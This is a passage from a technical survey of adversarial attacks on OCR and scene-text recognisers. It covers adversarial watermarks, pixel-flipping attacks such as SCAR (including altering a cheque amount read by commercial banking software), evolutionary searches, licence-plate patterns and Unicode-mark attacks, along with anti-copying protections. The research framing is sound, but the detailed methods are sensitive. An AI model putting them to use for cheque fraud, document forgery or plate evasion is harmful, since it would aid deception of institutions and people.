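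Chen and Xu thought the darkening-only version and the grey watermark looked more like real watermarks than the first version did, because they were darker and more complete. But the grey watermark also made the recogniser's output less predictable. The recogniser misread 71.5% of the images and output the target text for 55.1%. Tesseract misread all of these images but never output the target. It had misread only 17.1% with the plain watermark alone, so the adversarial changes caused errors in Tesseract too.

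Chen and Xu tried to remove the watermark by inpainting, which fills a selected area using the pixels around it, and gave the software the watermark's exact outline. The recogniser no longer output the target text for any image, but it still misread every image because inpainting had also erased parts of the letters.

They also demonstrated the attack on a driving licence, where it changed two characters of the licence number, and on a company's annual report, where it changed the revenue figures.

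### Adversarial lettering styles

Posters and advertisements often use decorative lettering, which gives an attacker another place to hide a perturbation. In *Generative Adversarial Examples for Sequential Text Recognition Models with Artistic Text Style*, Liu, Cao and Zhang (2022) hide it in the texture of the letters and their immediate surroundings.

Their method builds on an existing system that copies the style of a picture onto text. One network reshapes the letters, by an amount the user can set, and a second network paints a texture onto them. Liu and colleagues left the first network unchanged and trained a new version of the second with several goals:

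- The recogniser should output the target text. This part of the loss is the recogniser's own CTC or attention loss.
- A discriminator, a network trained to tell the two apart, should not be able to distinguish the adversarial lettering from ordinary lettering in the same style.
- Neighbouring pixels should have similar values, which suppresses visible noise.
- The texture should still match the original picture.

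Training fixes one substitute for every character. In the digit experiment, the recogniser was to read 1 as 5 and 4 as 2, so that 146535 became 521393. Unlike FAWA, the trained network does not need a separate optimisation for each new adversarial image, but an attacker who wants a different substitution has to train it again. The method draws the text from scratch, so it is better suited to creating a new sign than to altering an existing page.

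Liu and colleagues trained the same five designs that Xu and colleagues had attacked in 2020 on decorative lettering, then attacked them. On clean images, these recognisers read at least 99.8% of the words and all of the numbers correctly. The attack succeeded on every number, and on up to 100% of words, depending on how strongly the training favoured a normal appearance. However, the definition of success leaves it unclear whether all six characters had to match the target or any wrong output was enough.

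Attacks transferred very unevenly between recognisers. Images computed on CRNN fooled the other four recognisers 71% to 88% of the time on average, depending on how far the letters were reshaped. Images computed on RARE fooled the other four only 9% to 33% of the time. These rates may be higher than an attacker could expect in practice, because all five recognisers were trained on the same small set of letter drawings and on words of exactly six letters.

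### How natural the images look to people

Of these three groups, only Liu and colleagues tested how their images looked to people. They showed 40 participants pairs of images for two seconds and asked which image looked more realistic. Each pair contained one adversarial image and one in the same style without the attack. In about 1,000 judgements, participants chose the adversarial image 49.6% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

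This is good evidence that the adversarial texture does not look worse than the normal one at a glance. It is weaker evidence that people can't tell the two apart, since someone may notice a difference without finding either image more realistic. A clerk might also spend more than two seconds on a suspicious document. The attack trades success against appearance, and Liu and colleagues do not say which setting of that trade-off produced the 100 images they selected for participants, so the 49.6% and the 100% success rate may not apply to the same images.

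The claim that FAWA's images look natural rests on Chen and colleagues' judgement and on numerical measures of image similarity. The numbers are inconclusive because the perturbation figures exclude the watermark, which is the most visible change to the page. In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected that the watermarked text is hard to read. They offered no measurements, but Chen and colleagues also acknowledged that grey watermarks can hinder reading, so they added the colour conversion. Deng and colleagues instead put their perturbation in a repeating pattern behind the text to stop text detection from finding the text.

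Later evidence suggests that an adversarial watermark need not make a page much harder to read than a plain watermark does. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models with such watermarks and asked 15 volunteers whether they could read everything on a page. The volunteers said yes in 97.6% to 97.9% of ratings for attacked pages and in 98.4% for pages with a plain watermark.

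But a legible page can still look suspicious, and the volunteers did not have to judge that. Whether it does probably depends on the document as much as on the pixels. A company's name across its own report is unremarkable, but a single grey word over the total on an invoice attracts attention. FAWA has to place its watermark over the text it changes, so an attacker has to choose a document where a watermark there makes sense, or cover the page with harmless ones, as in the film review.

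## Changing few pixels, or attacking without gradients

An attacker can also keep a perturbation inconspicuous by changing very few pixels. This is almost the only option on a black-and-white image, where a pixel can only be flipped. Cheque processing and many other business systems convert scans to black and white before reading them. This step, called binarisation, erases faint grey noise. The threshold is typically in the middle of the 256 grey levels, so a white pixel has to darken by 128 levels before it turns black. The shift of 8 levels in the earlier example would have no effect.

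Gradient attacks adapt badly to black-and-white images. An attacker could treat the pixels as greyscale, run PGD and round the result, but the rounding undoes all the small changes. Larger changes remain after rounding, but they flip a great many pixels because these attacks change nearly every pixel.

The L0 distance measures the size of a change by counting the pixels that differ between the original and altered images. The attacker therefore faces a combinatorial search for the best set of pixels to flip. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, but there are about 35 quadrillion ways to choose seven of them.

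### SCAR: one pixel at a time

Eric Balkanski and colleagues were the first to study this problem, in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020). Their attack, SCAR, needs no weights or gradients, but it does need the recogniser's confidence in its output. With $F(x')_y$ for the confidence in the correct text $y$, the gain from flipping pixel $p$ is

$$g_p=F(x')_y-F(x'\text{ with pixel }p\text{ flipped})_y$$

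The simplest version of the attack measures the gain from flipping each pixel, flips the best one and repeats. It stops when the output changes or the number of flips reaches a limit. This finds small perturbations, but it needs many queries, about 5,500 for seven flips on an MNIST digit, and a stray black dot on white paper is easy to see.

SCAR avoids the dots by flipping only pixels on the boundary between black and white, those with at least one neighbour of the opposite colour. The strokes then look slightly rough. To reduce the number of queries, it first tests the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and any pixels that lowered the confidence a lot when tested in the previous round. If flipping one of these lowers the confidence by at least 0.1, SCAR flips the one that lowers it most and does not test the rest of the boundary.

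Balkanski and colleagues limit the number of pixel flips to a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character, so a four-letter word with 400 ink pixels allows 20 flips. The limit does not grow with word length, so the attack has to find a weak spot.

On a digit classifier, the simple version needed at most seven pixel flips to succeed on 80% of images. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries, and both versions eventually reached almost 100% success on neural classifiers of digits and letters. SimBA, an existing attack that tries pixels at random and keeps any flip that helps, levelled off at about 40% on digits and 65% on letters.

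Choosing pixels at random worked even less well on longer text. Balkanski and colleagues trained a CTC recogniser on handwritten amounts of two to eight digits from Uruguayan bank cheques, in images of about 50,000 pixels. SimBA succeeded on fewer than 20% of the images because it scattered its flips over different digits. An untargeted attack needs only one digit to be misread, and flips spread over several digits may not change how any of them is read.

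### Which words change

In the test on Tesseract 4.1.1 mentioned earlier, where flipping a single pixel was often enough, an attack counted as a success only if the output was a different English dictionary word, so "oe" for "one" did not count. The words were small (Arial at size 15), so a single pixel can bridge or break a stroke.

In their full word list, SCAR changed 76 of the 100 words within its limit. Of the 76 outputs, 37 are as long as the original, 28 are shorter and 11 longer. "Race" became "rate", "warp" became "war" and "deep" became "sleep". Deletions might have been more common without the dictionary rule, since removing a letter often leaves a non-word. The rule probably also explains most of the failures, because some words have no close neighbour in the dictionary.

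It took five flips to make Tesseract read "idle" as "die". At each step, most possible flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct word, which is another reason random flips work badly.

Tesseract accepts greyscale images, whereas a cheque reader needs black-and-white input. Song and Shmatikov had already fooled an earlier version of Tesseract with faint grey changes. Allowing only flips between black and white was therefore a choice made for the experiment, and an attacker who can also use grey has more options.

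### No guarantee for the attacker

These results do not mean that every classifier of black-and-white images is fragile. Balkanski and colleagues proved that some classifiers withstand a large number of flips, at least on some images. Their construction gives each of $m$ classes a template of $d$ black and white pixels and assigns an image to the template it matches best. Randomly chosen templates differ from one another in about half of their pixels. An image identical to one template therefore keeps its label until the attacker has flipped about a quarter of all pixels. More exactly, it withstands

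$$\frac{d}{4}-\frac{\sqrt{2d\log m}}{2}$$

flips. For ten classes and 784 pixels, that is about 166, compared with the seven that were usually enough on the real digit classifier.

The proof covers only the most robust image in each class, and random templates can't read handwriting. A second proof covers a random image, but for a classifier that essentially decides whether an image has more black or white pixels. The guaranteed average for that classifier is $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips, or 3.5 for an image of MNIST's size. The theorems show that no attack can succeed with few flips on every classifier, but they are no reason to expect a working recogniser to be robust.

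### Cheques

A cheque states its amount twice, in digits and in words. Processing software reads each with a separate recogniser and flags the cheque if the two results differ or if either recogniser has low confidence. An attacker therefore has to make both recognisers output the same wrong amount.

Choosing that amount is difficult because the software gives scores only for the few amounts it ranks as most likely, and the lists for the two parts of a clean cheque may share only the true amount. Balkanski and colleagues therefore first ran SCAR without a target on both parts, which lowered the confidence in the true amount and brought other amounts onto the lists. For each wrong amount, they then took the lower of its two scores, chose the amount for which this was highest, and ran a targeted version of SCAR on both parts.

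They licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks and attacked 111 cheques. On 19 of them (17.1%), both recognisers output the same wrong amount. In about three quarters of these cases, each recogniser gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. The averages for these high-confidence cases were:

| Part of the cheque | Pixels flipped | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in digits | 11.8 | 1,615 |
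| Amount in words | 14.9 | 8,757 |

The cheque images were about 1,000 pixels wide, so about 27 flipped pixels are very hard to notice. In one example, the system read a $401 cheque as $701, with at least 80% confidence for both parts.

A fraudster would face obstacles that the experiment avoided. The attack takes more than 10,000 queries per cheque and needs confidence scores, which is feasible with a licensed copy of the software but much less so through a bank's app. The attack also picks the wrong amount that is easiest to reach, which could be lower than the true one. Printing the altered cheque and photographing it would probably destroy the small changes, so Balkanski and colleagues suggest feeding the image file to the banking app in place of the phone's camera picture. The tests date from 2020, and the software has probably changed since. In those tests, checking one recogniser against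 another made the attack much harder but did not prevent it.

### Flipping pixels in pairs

*A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems* (Bayram and Barner, 2022) builds on SCAR with a method called ECoBA. According to *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), ECoBA tests how much the classifier's confidence would fall if each background pixel were turned into ink or each ink pixel were erased. It sorts the useful flips of each kind by their effect, then works down both lists together, adding one ink pixel and erasing another at each step.

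The total amount of ink therefore stays the same, which may make the change less noticeable. An attack budget of $k=5$ means five pairs, or ten changed pixels, which is an L0 distance of 10 in SCAR's terms.

Testing every pixel of an MNIST digit once takes 784 queries, after which the attack can flip pixels in the order listed. This takes fewer queries than measuring the gains again after each flip, as SCAR does, but it ignores interactions between pixels. For example, erasing either of two neighbouring pixels may break the same stroke, so erasing the second adds little once the first is gone.

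Bayram and Barner tested ECoBA on two datasets and three classification networks. Despite the paper's title, these networks are image classifiers, not complete OCR systems, so the results are weaker evidence about words than Balkanski and colleagues' tests on Tesseract and cheque software.

### A handful of pixels in a photograph

Pixels in photographs of signs and labels can take any colour or grey value, so an attacker has to choose both which pixels to change and what values to give them. In *Less Is Better*, Xu, Dai and Cao (2021) attacked scene-text recognisers this way, using only the output probabilities. They relied on the recurrent layers to spread the effect of a few altered pixels to letters some distance away.

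The search method was differential evolution, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, each of which can be a list of pixel positions and new values. To make a new candidate, it takes three existing ones, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$v=a+F\,(b-c)$$

where $F$ is a constant that sets the size of the step. If the three candidates alter pixels in columns 40, 52 and 46, and $F$ is 0.5, the new candidate alters column 43. The method then mixes some of these new values with those of an old candidate, queries the recogniser and keeps whichever of the two does more damage. With 50 candidates and 100 rounds, that amounts to 5,000 queries for one image.

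*The Best Protection is Attack* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Discrete Differential Evolution (AD²E), a version that needs fewer queries, partly because it searches a limited set of positions and values instead of a continuous range. For example, a greyscale word image of 100 by 32 pixels allows about 819,000 different single-pixel changes if all 256 grey levels are available, but at most 6,400 if the new value has to be black or white.

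The other part comes from changing how the population evolves. Ordinary differential evolution replaces a whole generation at once, so it can test many candidates in parallel, but a good candidate isn't used until the next round. Replacing candidates one by one uses each improvement immediately and converges in fewer queries, but it takes longer to run and gets stuck more easily. According to Guo and colleagues, AD²E estimates in each round whether the population contains a candidate close to success. If so, it replaces candidates one by one, and otherwise it replaces the whole generation. It stops if it detects that the search is stuck.

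Guo and colleagues conclude from a comparison on four datasets that AD²E comes close to the success rates of other attacks while changing fewer pixels and using less knowledge of the model. *The Best Protection is Attack* reports that AD²E did much better than earlier methods on Baidu OCR. An attack that can query Baidu OCR should have an advantage over images computed on other recognisers, like those that Xu, Chen and colleagues sent to it in 2020. Sun and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can use queries even against a page reader that returns only text.

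The stated purpose of AD²E is to protect privacy. Someone who posts a photograph containing an address could alter a few pixels so that software can't collect the text but people can still read it. However, if the software gets only one letter of a street name wrong, the street can still be identified.

### Why attacks stop at the first wrong letter

Most untargeted attacks have this weakness because their objective does not reward further damage. The loss that Yang, Zheng and colleagues designed in *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks against Scene Text Recognition* (ICPR 2020) is a clear example. They attacked ASTER, a recogniser with an attention decoder, and wanted a high success rate with as little perturbation as possible. Their attack uses gradients and does not limit the number of pixels, so "cost" in the title means the size of the perturbation.

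At each position $t$, let $d_t$ be the score of the correct character minus the score of its closest rival. A positive $d_t$ means that the recogniser still reads the character correctly. In the form that Guo and colleagues give, the attack minimises

$$L=S\cdot H\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(d_t,0)$$

$$S=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t),\qquad H=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(k\cdot\min_t d_t\big)$$

The sum adds the leads of the characters the recogniser still reads correctly, and $S$ is the recogniser's confidence in the whole word. The factor $H$ depends only on the character with the smallest lead. It is close to 1 while every character is read correctly, and for a large constant $k$ it drops almost to 0 as soon as one is misread.

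For a four-letter word with leads of 5, 4, 1 and 6, $k = 10$ and only one serious rival per letter, the loss is 11.4. If the attack pushes the third lead down to −0.5 and leaves the other letters alone, the loss falls to 0.04. The attack can then reduce the loss very little further, even though the recogniser still reads three of the four letters with high confidence.

This design is efficient if any wrong string counts as a success. Without $H$ and $S$, the sum would reach 0 only when every letter was wrong, which would require a larger perturbation.

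### Recoverable and unrecoverable errors

An error is recoverable if someone who sees only the output can work out the original text. For example, "hospitol" can be corrected to "hospital", the only common English word one letter away. A dictionary or a language model can make such corrections automatically, and the tests with altered spellings showed that some recent text-reading models make them without being asked.

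The table compares this with other possible errors. The wrong positions come from comparing the output with the original letter by letter.

| Original | Output | Wrong positions | Edit distance | Character error rate | Can a dictionary restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | hospitol | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 | yes |
| hospital | ospital | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 | yes |
| hospital | bncqzfek | 8 of 8 | 8 | 1 | no |
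| hire | fire | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 | no |

All four count as successes for an untargeted attack. "Bncqzfek" shares no letter with "hospital", so it gives a spelling checker no basis for choosing "hospital" over any other eight-letter word. "Ospital" is wrong in every position because all the letters have moved one place to the left, but it is still easy to read. A paper on attacks meant to destroy words should therefore report edit distances as well as the number of wrong positions.

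If an attack makes the OCR system read "hire" as "fire", a dictionary check can't correct the error, because "fire" is also a word. SCAR's successes on Tesseract all produce real words in this way, because Balkanski and colleagues counted a misreading as a success only if it was in the dictionary.

### Attacking every letter at once

*Towards Irreversible Attack* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing attacks on scene-text recognisers produce only a few wrong characters, which a dictionary or language model could easily correct. Its method, Multi-Population Coevolution Search (MPCS), is designed to make the recogniser misread every character.

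Simply asking an ordinary search for more damage does not achieve this, because the altered pixels tend to gather in one part of the word. Li and colleagues call this attack pixel concentration. A simple calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose a recogniser gives each letter of "hospital" a probability of 0.99, so that the whole word has a probability of 0.92, and the attacker may change eight pixels:

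- If all eight pixels go on the "a" and reduce its probability to 0.01, the probability of the word falls to 0.009.
- If each letter gets one pixel, which reduces its probability to 0.90, the probability of the word falls only to 0.43.

In an eight-letter word, a search that minimises the probability of the whole word will concentrate on one letter, such as an "a", and leave the other seven readable. Once the "a" is misread, further changes to it may still lower the word's probability more than starting on another letter would.

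MPCS replaces the single objective with a separate one for each character and gives each character its own population of candidate pixels. Candidates in the population for "h" are scored only on how well they disrupt the "h", so extra damage to the "a" does not improve their score. The search then has to find pixels for all eight letters, including those that are hard to change.

Choosing pixels separately for each letter creates a problem that Li and colleagues call joint perturbation shift. When the attack combines these pixels in one image, those chosen for one letter also affect how the recogniser reads its neighbours. In SCAR's attack on "idle", most flips strengthened the correct reading, which suggests that pixels chosen for one letter could easily undo the damage to another.

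Suppose the "o" in "hospital" leads its closest rival by 2.0, and its population contains two candidates:

| Candidate for the "o" | Lead with this candidate alone | Lead with the other letters' pixels added |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Judged separately, A is better. In the combined image, A leaves the "o" readable and B does not.

Li and colleagues address this problem with a coevolution energy function. An energy function gives each solution a single number for the search to minimise. In coevolution, the populations evolve side by side and influence one another's scores. Evolutionary algorithms usually do this by inserting a candidate into the image together with the current best candidates from the other populations and scoring the combination. In the example, the search would then keep B.

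The combined score must not reward further damage to a letter that is already wrong. If it added up the leads of all eight letters, one letter at −20 and seven at +2 would total −6, which would count as better than the −4 from eight letters at −0.5. Counting only the positive leads, as the sum in Yang and colleagues' loss does, gives 14 for the first case and 0 for the second.

Li and colleagues report that MPCS outperformed existing attacks on recent scene-text recognisers. Making every letter wrong is a much stricter goal than causing any error. If an attack changed each letter with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would change all eight letters of "hospital" only 43% of the time, but it would almost never leave the word intact. Two attacks can therefore both have conventional success rates close to 100% and still differ greatly in how often they change every letter.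 The stricter goal probably also requires altering more pixels than stopping at the first wrong letter, which reduces the advantage of minimal-pixel attacks.

A word may still be recoverable even if the recogniser gets eight letters wrong. Its length may be unchanged, and if the wrong letters look like the right ones, a program that knows which letters recognisers tend to confuse could reverse some of the changes. Readers can also use context. If an ambulance took a patient to the nearest "bncqzfek", they can guess the word without any of its letters. The attack is therefore better suited to isolated words, such as names on signs, than to running text.

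MPCS is therefore most useful for hiding text from software or making a transcription worthless. However, a forger who wants to turn "hire" into "fire", or change the amount on a cheque, needs a single plausible change that leaves every other character intact.

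## Attacks that survive printing, photography and screen capture

Most of the attacks described so far give the recogniser an image file with every pixel exactly as the attacker set it. Someone who mails a printed invoice or publishes a protected page on a website doesn't have that control, because the perturbation must first survive printing, photography or screen capture.

### What a capture does to a perturbation

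A scanner or camera measures the page on its own grid of pixels, which rarely lines up with the original image's. Printing spreads the ink and turns greys into patterns of dots, and a camera adds blur, uneven light and perspective. JPEG compression then discards fine detail. It more than halved the success rate of Chen and Xu's attack on a recogniser of Chinese text. A screenshot does less damage because it copies the screen's pixels exactly, but the person taking it may have zoomed the page or captured only part of it.

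Shrinking an image damages fine patterns most. If four neighbouring pixels have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, halving the image's width by averaging them in pairs gives 0.8 and 0.8, and the pattern disappears. The broader pattern 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 becomes 0.9, 0.7 and survives. An ordinary attack does not favour the broader pattern, because it computes the loss for only one version of the image.

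To find perturbations that last, the attacker averages the loss over many simulated captures:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x+\delta),t')\big]+\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $T$ is a random change, such as rescaling, rotation or dimming, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over these changes. At each step, the attack applies a few random changes to the current image and updates it using the average of the resulting gradients. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 0.1 at full size and 5.0 at half size, while another gives 1.0 at both. The first is better for an ordinary attack, which minimises only the full-size loss. Averaged over both sizes, the losses are 2.55 and 1.0, so the second is better under the new objective.

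According to *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), expectation over transformation makes adversarial patches robust to several physical changes at once. The method usually requires a larger perturbation, and attackers can only prepare for the changes they simulate.

### Printing and scanning

Song and Shmatikov tried a printed attack on Tesseract in 2018. They added rescaling to their digital attack and continued the optimisation until the CTC loss was very small, so that Tesseract would be confident in the target word. They then printed the result on A4 paper, scanned it at 72 dots per inch and gave the scan to Tesseract. At that resolution, a whole A4 page measures only about 595 by 842 pixels.

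They show one success, in which Tesseract read a printed "superiority" as "inferiority". The L2 distance was 14.3, about five times that of the digital attack, and the noise is easy to see. If the distance is measured on Tesseract's own pixel scale, it is equivalent to turning about 50 white pixels black, compared with two or three for the digital attack.

The main obstacle was that Tesseract rejects noisy images, and a perturbation large enough to survive scanning often made the scan too noisy. In a test on 500 images of words, the rejection rate rose with the size of the perturbation. Other factors also matter, since Tesseract accepted this scan but rejected the much fainter perturbation of "implicitly". Song and Shmatikov give no success rate for printed words, so their example shows only that the attack is possible.

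Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a recent document recogniser. Rejection may be less of an obstacle now, because newer models seem to return empty output less often. But the attack would still have to survive scanning and make the model output one exact word without changing the rest of the line.

### Licence plates

Licence-plate readers are harder to attack than flatbed scanners because distance, angle and light change with every photograph. In the most recent physical study, *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) mounted a printed pattern around a plate without covering any of it. They attacked fast-alpr, an open-source system, with full knowledge of its weights, and used commercial AI coding assistants to write all the code.

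The attack targeted both steps of the system, text detection and recognition. During optimisation, it fitted the pattern to the plate's perspective in 240 photographs and randomly varied its brightness. Kalidasu and Ganapathy computed one pattern to prevent correct readings and another to make the system output a chosen plate number that differed from the real one in two characters. The system often missed the plate even without a pattern, so the table gives the relative fall in correct readings.

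| Test | Fall in correct readings | Chosen number output |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern added digitally | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| Printed pattern, all conditions | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Printed pattern, best lighting | 60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |

Causing a misreading was again much easier than making the system output text chosen by the attacker. The digital and printed tests used partly different photographs, so the difference between their results only roughly indicates how much printing and photography weaken the attack.

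At night with a camera flash, the disruption pattern increased correct readings by 35% instead of reducing them. Plates reflect a flash strongly, which kept the characters legible. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the pattern also helped the system find the plate, because they had optimised it to make the detection model draw a box around the whole pattern.

In digital tests, correct readings more than doubled when the optimisation left out simulated changes of perspective, and the system output the chosen number 70% less often. The loss also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours broad shapes over fine noise. Without this penalty, correct readings almost doubled and the targeted attack failed almost completely.

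The study covered one car, one plate and one system, and its authors do not claim that the patterns would work elsewhere. They list a much higher physical success rate, 91.4%, for an earlier targeted attack by Zha and colleagues that shone spots of light onto the plate, but add that no earlier study had tested difficult lighting. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on the road against a commercial system whose weights are secret.

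### Marks stored in the text itself

An attacker who supplies text instead of an image can avoid much of the damage from capture. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 combining marks, such as accents and hooks, which attach to the preceding letter. A text file stores these marks as characters, so any program that displays the text redraws them, and they grow with the letters when a reader zooms in.

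*When Vision Fails*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Boucher and colleagues, uses these marks to attack a defence that some text-processing systems could adopt against invisible characters. Attackers can hide such characters in a text to confuse a translation program or a filter for abusive comments. Turning the text into an image and reading it with OCR removes the invisible characters, but it doesn't remove visible marks.

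The attack uses differential evolution, the gradient-free search described earlier. Each candidate is a list of up to five marks and where to insert them. With 32 candidates and 10 rounds, one search tries about 350 versions of a sentence. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but when the target is a classifier, the search uses the classifier's scores. The table shows the effect of allowing five marks, measured on 500 attacked texts for each system. The translation score, chrF, compares the output with a reference translation.

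| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | edits between input and output | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then English–French translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then a classifier of abusive comments | correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German–English translator that reads images of text | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |

If TrOCR had only ignored the marks, its output would have been five edits away from the marked text. The actual distance was higher, so it also misread letters. With only two marks, the classifier did worse than random guessing. These attacks cause errors, but none made TrOCR output a sentence the attacker had chosen.

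Boucher and colleagues surveyed 194 people online to test whether the text was still readable. Between 93.3% and 97.9% retyped the sample sentences correctly, and most mistakes substituted a similar word, such as "tube" for "tub". Participants also judged whether 12 sentences were abusive. Between 93.8% and 99.0% correctly judged the six sentences that the classifier had mislabelled.

This is good evidence that the text stays legible. The study had no comparison group reading unmarked sentences, so it can't show whether the marks caused the few mistakes. The marks are also plainly visible, and nobody asked participants whether the text looked suspicious.

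The evidence that the attack survives capture is more indirect. Boucher and colleagues suggest that one side in a lawsuit could print marked documents so that the other side's scans would be hard to search, but their tests used digital images in a single font. The marks should survive a scanner about as well as the dot on an "i", but another font would change their shape and position, which could weaken an attack computed for the first font.

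The simplest defence is to delete combining marks from the text before displaying it. The search pattern that Boucher and colleagues provide covers 112 of the 256 marks, so a defender would need to extend it. Deleting marks also damages text in languages that depend on them, and it is impossible for a paper document because the recogniser receives only an image.

### Protecting text from copying

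The same techniques can help an author who wants people, but not software, to be able to read a text. Websites that sell novels, for instance, often block copying, but a reader can still take screenshots and run OCR on them. The protection has to survive any changes the reader makes to the screenshots, and the author doesn't know which recogniser the reader will use.

Deng and colleagues' Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch, from 2023, is a small grey pattern that repeats behind the text and leaves the letters unchanged. It attacks text detection, so that the recogniser never receives the words. The detection model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to text, and the patch $p$ should make these probabilities small. With $F_j$ for the probability at pixel $j$ and $N$ for the number of pixels, the main part of the objective is

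$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,r_1,r_2}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}F_j\big(R_{r_2}(R_{r_1}(x)\text{ over tiled }p)\big)^2\Big]$$

This is a form of expectation over transformation. The first rescaling, $R_{r_1}$, changes the size of the letters before the pattern goes behind them. The second, $R_{r_2}$, changes the size of the finished page, as a copier might. Both scaling ranges start close to the original size and gradually widen to span 60% to 200%. Averaging over many page images $x$ lets an author compute the patch once and put it behind any text.

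Deng and colleagues used a detection model called CRAFT to compute the patch on 516 screenshots of English pages, then tested it on 80 others. Recall is the share of text a detection model finds, and the table shows how much of its original recall each model kept. The patch measured 30 by 30 pixels, and the columns give the average darkening of the white background.

| Text detection in | 9% darkening | 12% darkening |
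|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (white-box) | 3% | 0% |
| EasyOCR | 37% | 17% |
| PAN++ | 38% | 8% |
| PSENet | 55% | 30% |
| DBNet | 83% | 68% |

The paper elsewhere gives 8% for PAN++ at 9% darkening, so that figure is uncertain. EasyOCR's detection model is based on CRAFT, yet it found over a third of the text. DBNet found most of the text, but it also marked so many empty areas as text that its precision fell to about a quarter of its original value. Anyone copying the text would have to remove many false detections from the output.

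The protection still worked well against CRAFT after ordinary changes to a screenshot. At 9% darkening, CRAFT recovered 21% of its original recall after JPEG compression at quality 50, and about 29% after the page shrank to 60% of its size. The patch also hid Chinese, Arabic and Japanese text in the examples shown, although it was trained only on English pages. It protected very small letters less well. Deng and colleagues did not test printed pages or photographs of a screen.

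Commercial services from Alibaba and Baidu located most of the characters in the examples shown but made many spelling errors. Deng and colleagues give no error rates for these services. They judged 9% darkening acceptable to readers and 12% clearly unpleasant, without testing this with readers. People are therefore least likely to accept the setting that protects best.

*ProTegO* (2023) tries to avoid this compromise. It also puts an adversarial pattern behind the text, but it targets recognition and hides the pattern by switching rapidly between two complementary versions. If a background pixel alternates between grey levels of 210 and 250, a person sees a steady 230, while a screenshot captures only one of the two levels. *ProTegO* reports high protection rates against several designs of recognition model and successful trials on seven commercial services, including those of Microsoft,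 Apple and Baidu.

The switching works only on a live screen, so it does not protect a printed page or a saved image. It also appears vulnerable to averaging several screenshots, since the two patterns should largely cancel out, as they do for the eye. A long-exposure photograph could have the same effect.

A later paper, *Universal Adversarial Watermarking for Text Image Protection Via Template Based Underpainting*, describes a background that disrupts OCR and carries a hidden message, so that the owner of a text can trace who copied it if it leaks anyway.

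### Whether the protection works on current page readers

No published study seems to have tested either of the 2023 methods on a generative page reader. The underpainting patch may fail against one, because it hides text from a detection model, and a page reader that writes out the whole page at once has no separate detection step. Hybrid systems, which find the regions of a page first, may still be vulnerable. *ProTegO*'s pattern targets recognition, so it has a better chance of disrupting a page reader, but its tests predate current page readers.

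The closest recent evidence comes from Salaun and colleagues' tests in 2026, which used much more visible changes. They wanted to stop students from copying assignments into a chatbot, so they widened the spacing, varied the darkness of the letters and laid diagonal stripes over the page. They tested Tesseract, EasyOCR and GOT-OCR2, a page reader from 2024. The table gives character error rates before and after these changes.

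| Recogniser | Nine university assignments | School reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9% → 55.9% | 7.3% → 81.1% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% → 100.0% | 1.0% → 38.8% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% → 48.1% | 0.8% → 90.4% |

The protection nearly defeated GOT-OCR2 on the school passages but had much less effect on the assignments, where the word error rate fell slightly. The assignments are a less informative comparison because GOT-OCR2 had already misread almost a third of the characters on the clean versions. Visible interference can disrupt a page reader, but results on one set of documents are a poor guide to results on another.

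Faint adversarial noise had far less effect on whole pages. When Salaun and colleagues attacked selected lines with changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, GOT-OCR2's error rate on the full page stayed below 1%. Much of the page was unaltered, which keeps this figure low. On the attacked lines alone, the strongest attack raised the rate to between 53% and 58%, but this took changes of up to 64/255. GOT-OCR2 also reads isolated lines badly, with error rates of about 20% even under the faintest attacks.

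A poor transcription can still be good enough to use. Salaun and colleagues gave ChatGPT the extracted text of the assignments and asked it to complete them. It failed only 22% of the time with EasyOCR's output, even though more than half the characters were wrong. It failed 44% of the time with GOT-OCR2's output and 100% of the time with Tesseract's. The experiment did not test uploading the screenshot directly to a chatbot that accepts images, which a student could also do.

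Changes that stop OCR software from reading a page may also stop people from reading it. Four experts in typography, design and psychology all found the diagonal stripes unreadable, and the protected pages in the table had diagonal stripes, at 25 degrees. The experts found vertical stripes readable, so a better design may exist. Nguyen, Tran and Huynh, in *Legibility vs. Extractability*, also looked for visual effects that leave screenshots readable to students but not to OCR.

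A design that works today must also withstand any tool that someone copying the text might use later. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* reports that ordinary image-editing models, given simple text instructions, removed protective perturbations in eight case studies. Those cases concern images in general. Protection on a page of text could be harder to remove, because the editing model would also have to leave every letter unchanged.

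## Attacks on models that read whole pages

A word-level recogniser receives a single word or line that another program has already cut out and put in order. A system that reads a whole page also has to find the text, put it in order and end its output at the right point. An attacker can interfere with any of these steps without making one letter look like another.

### What a page adds

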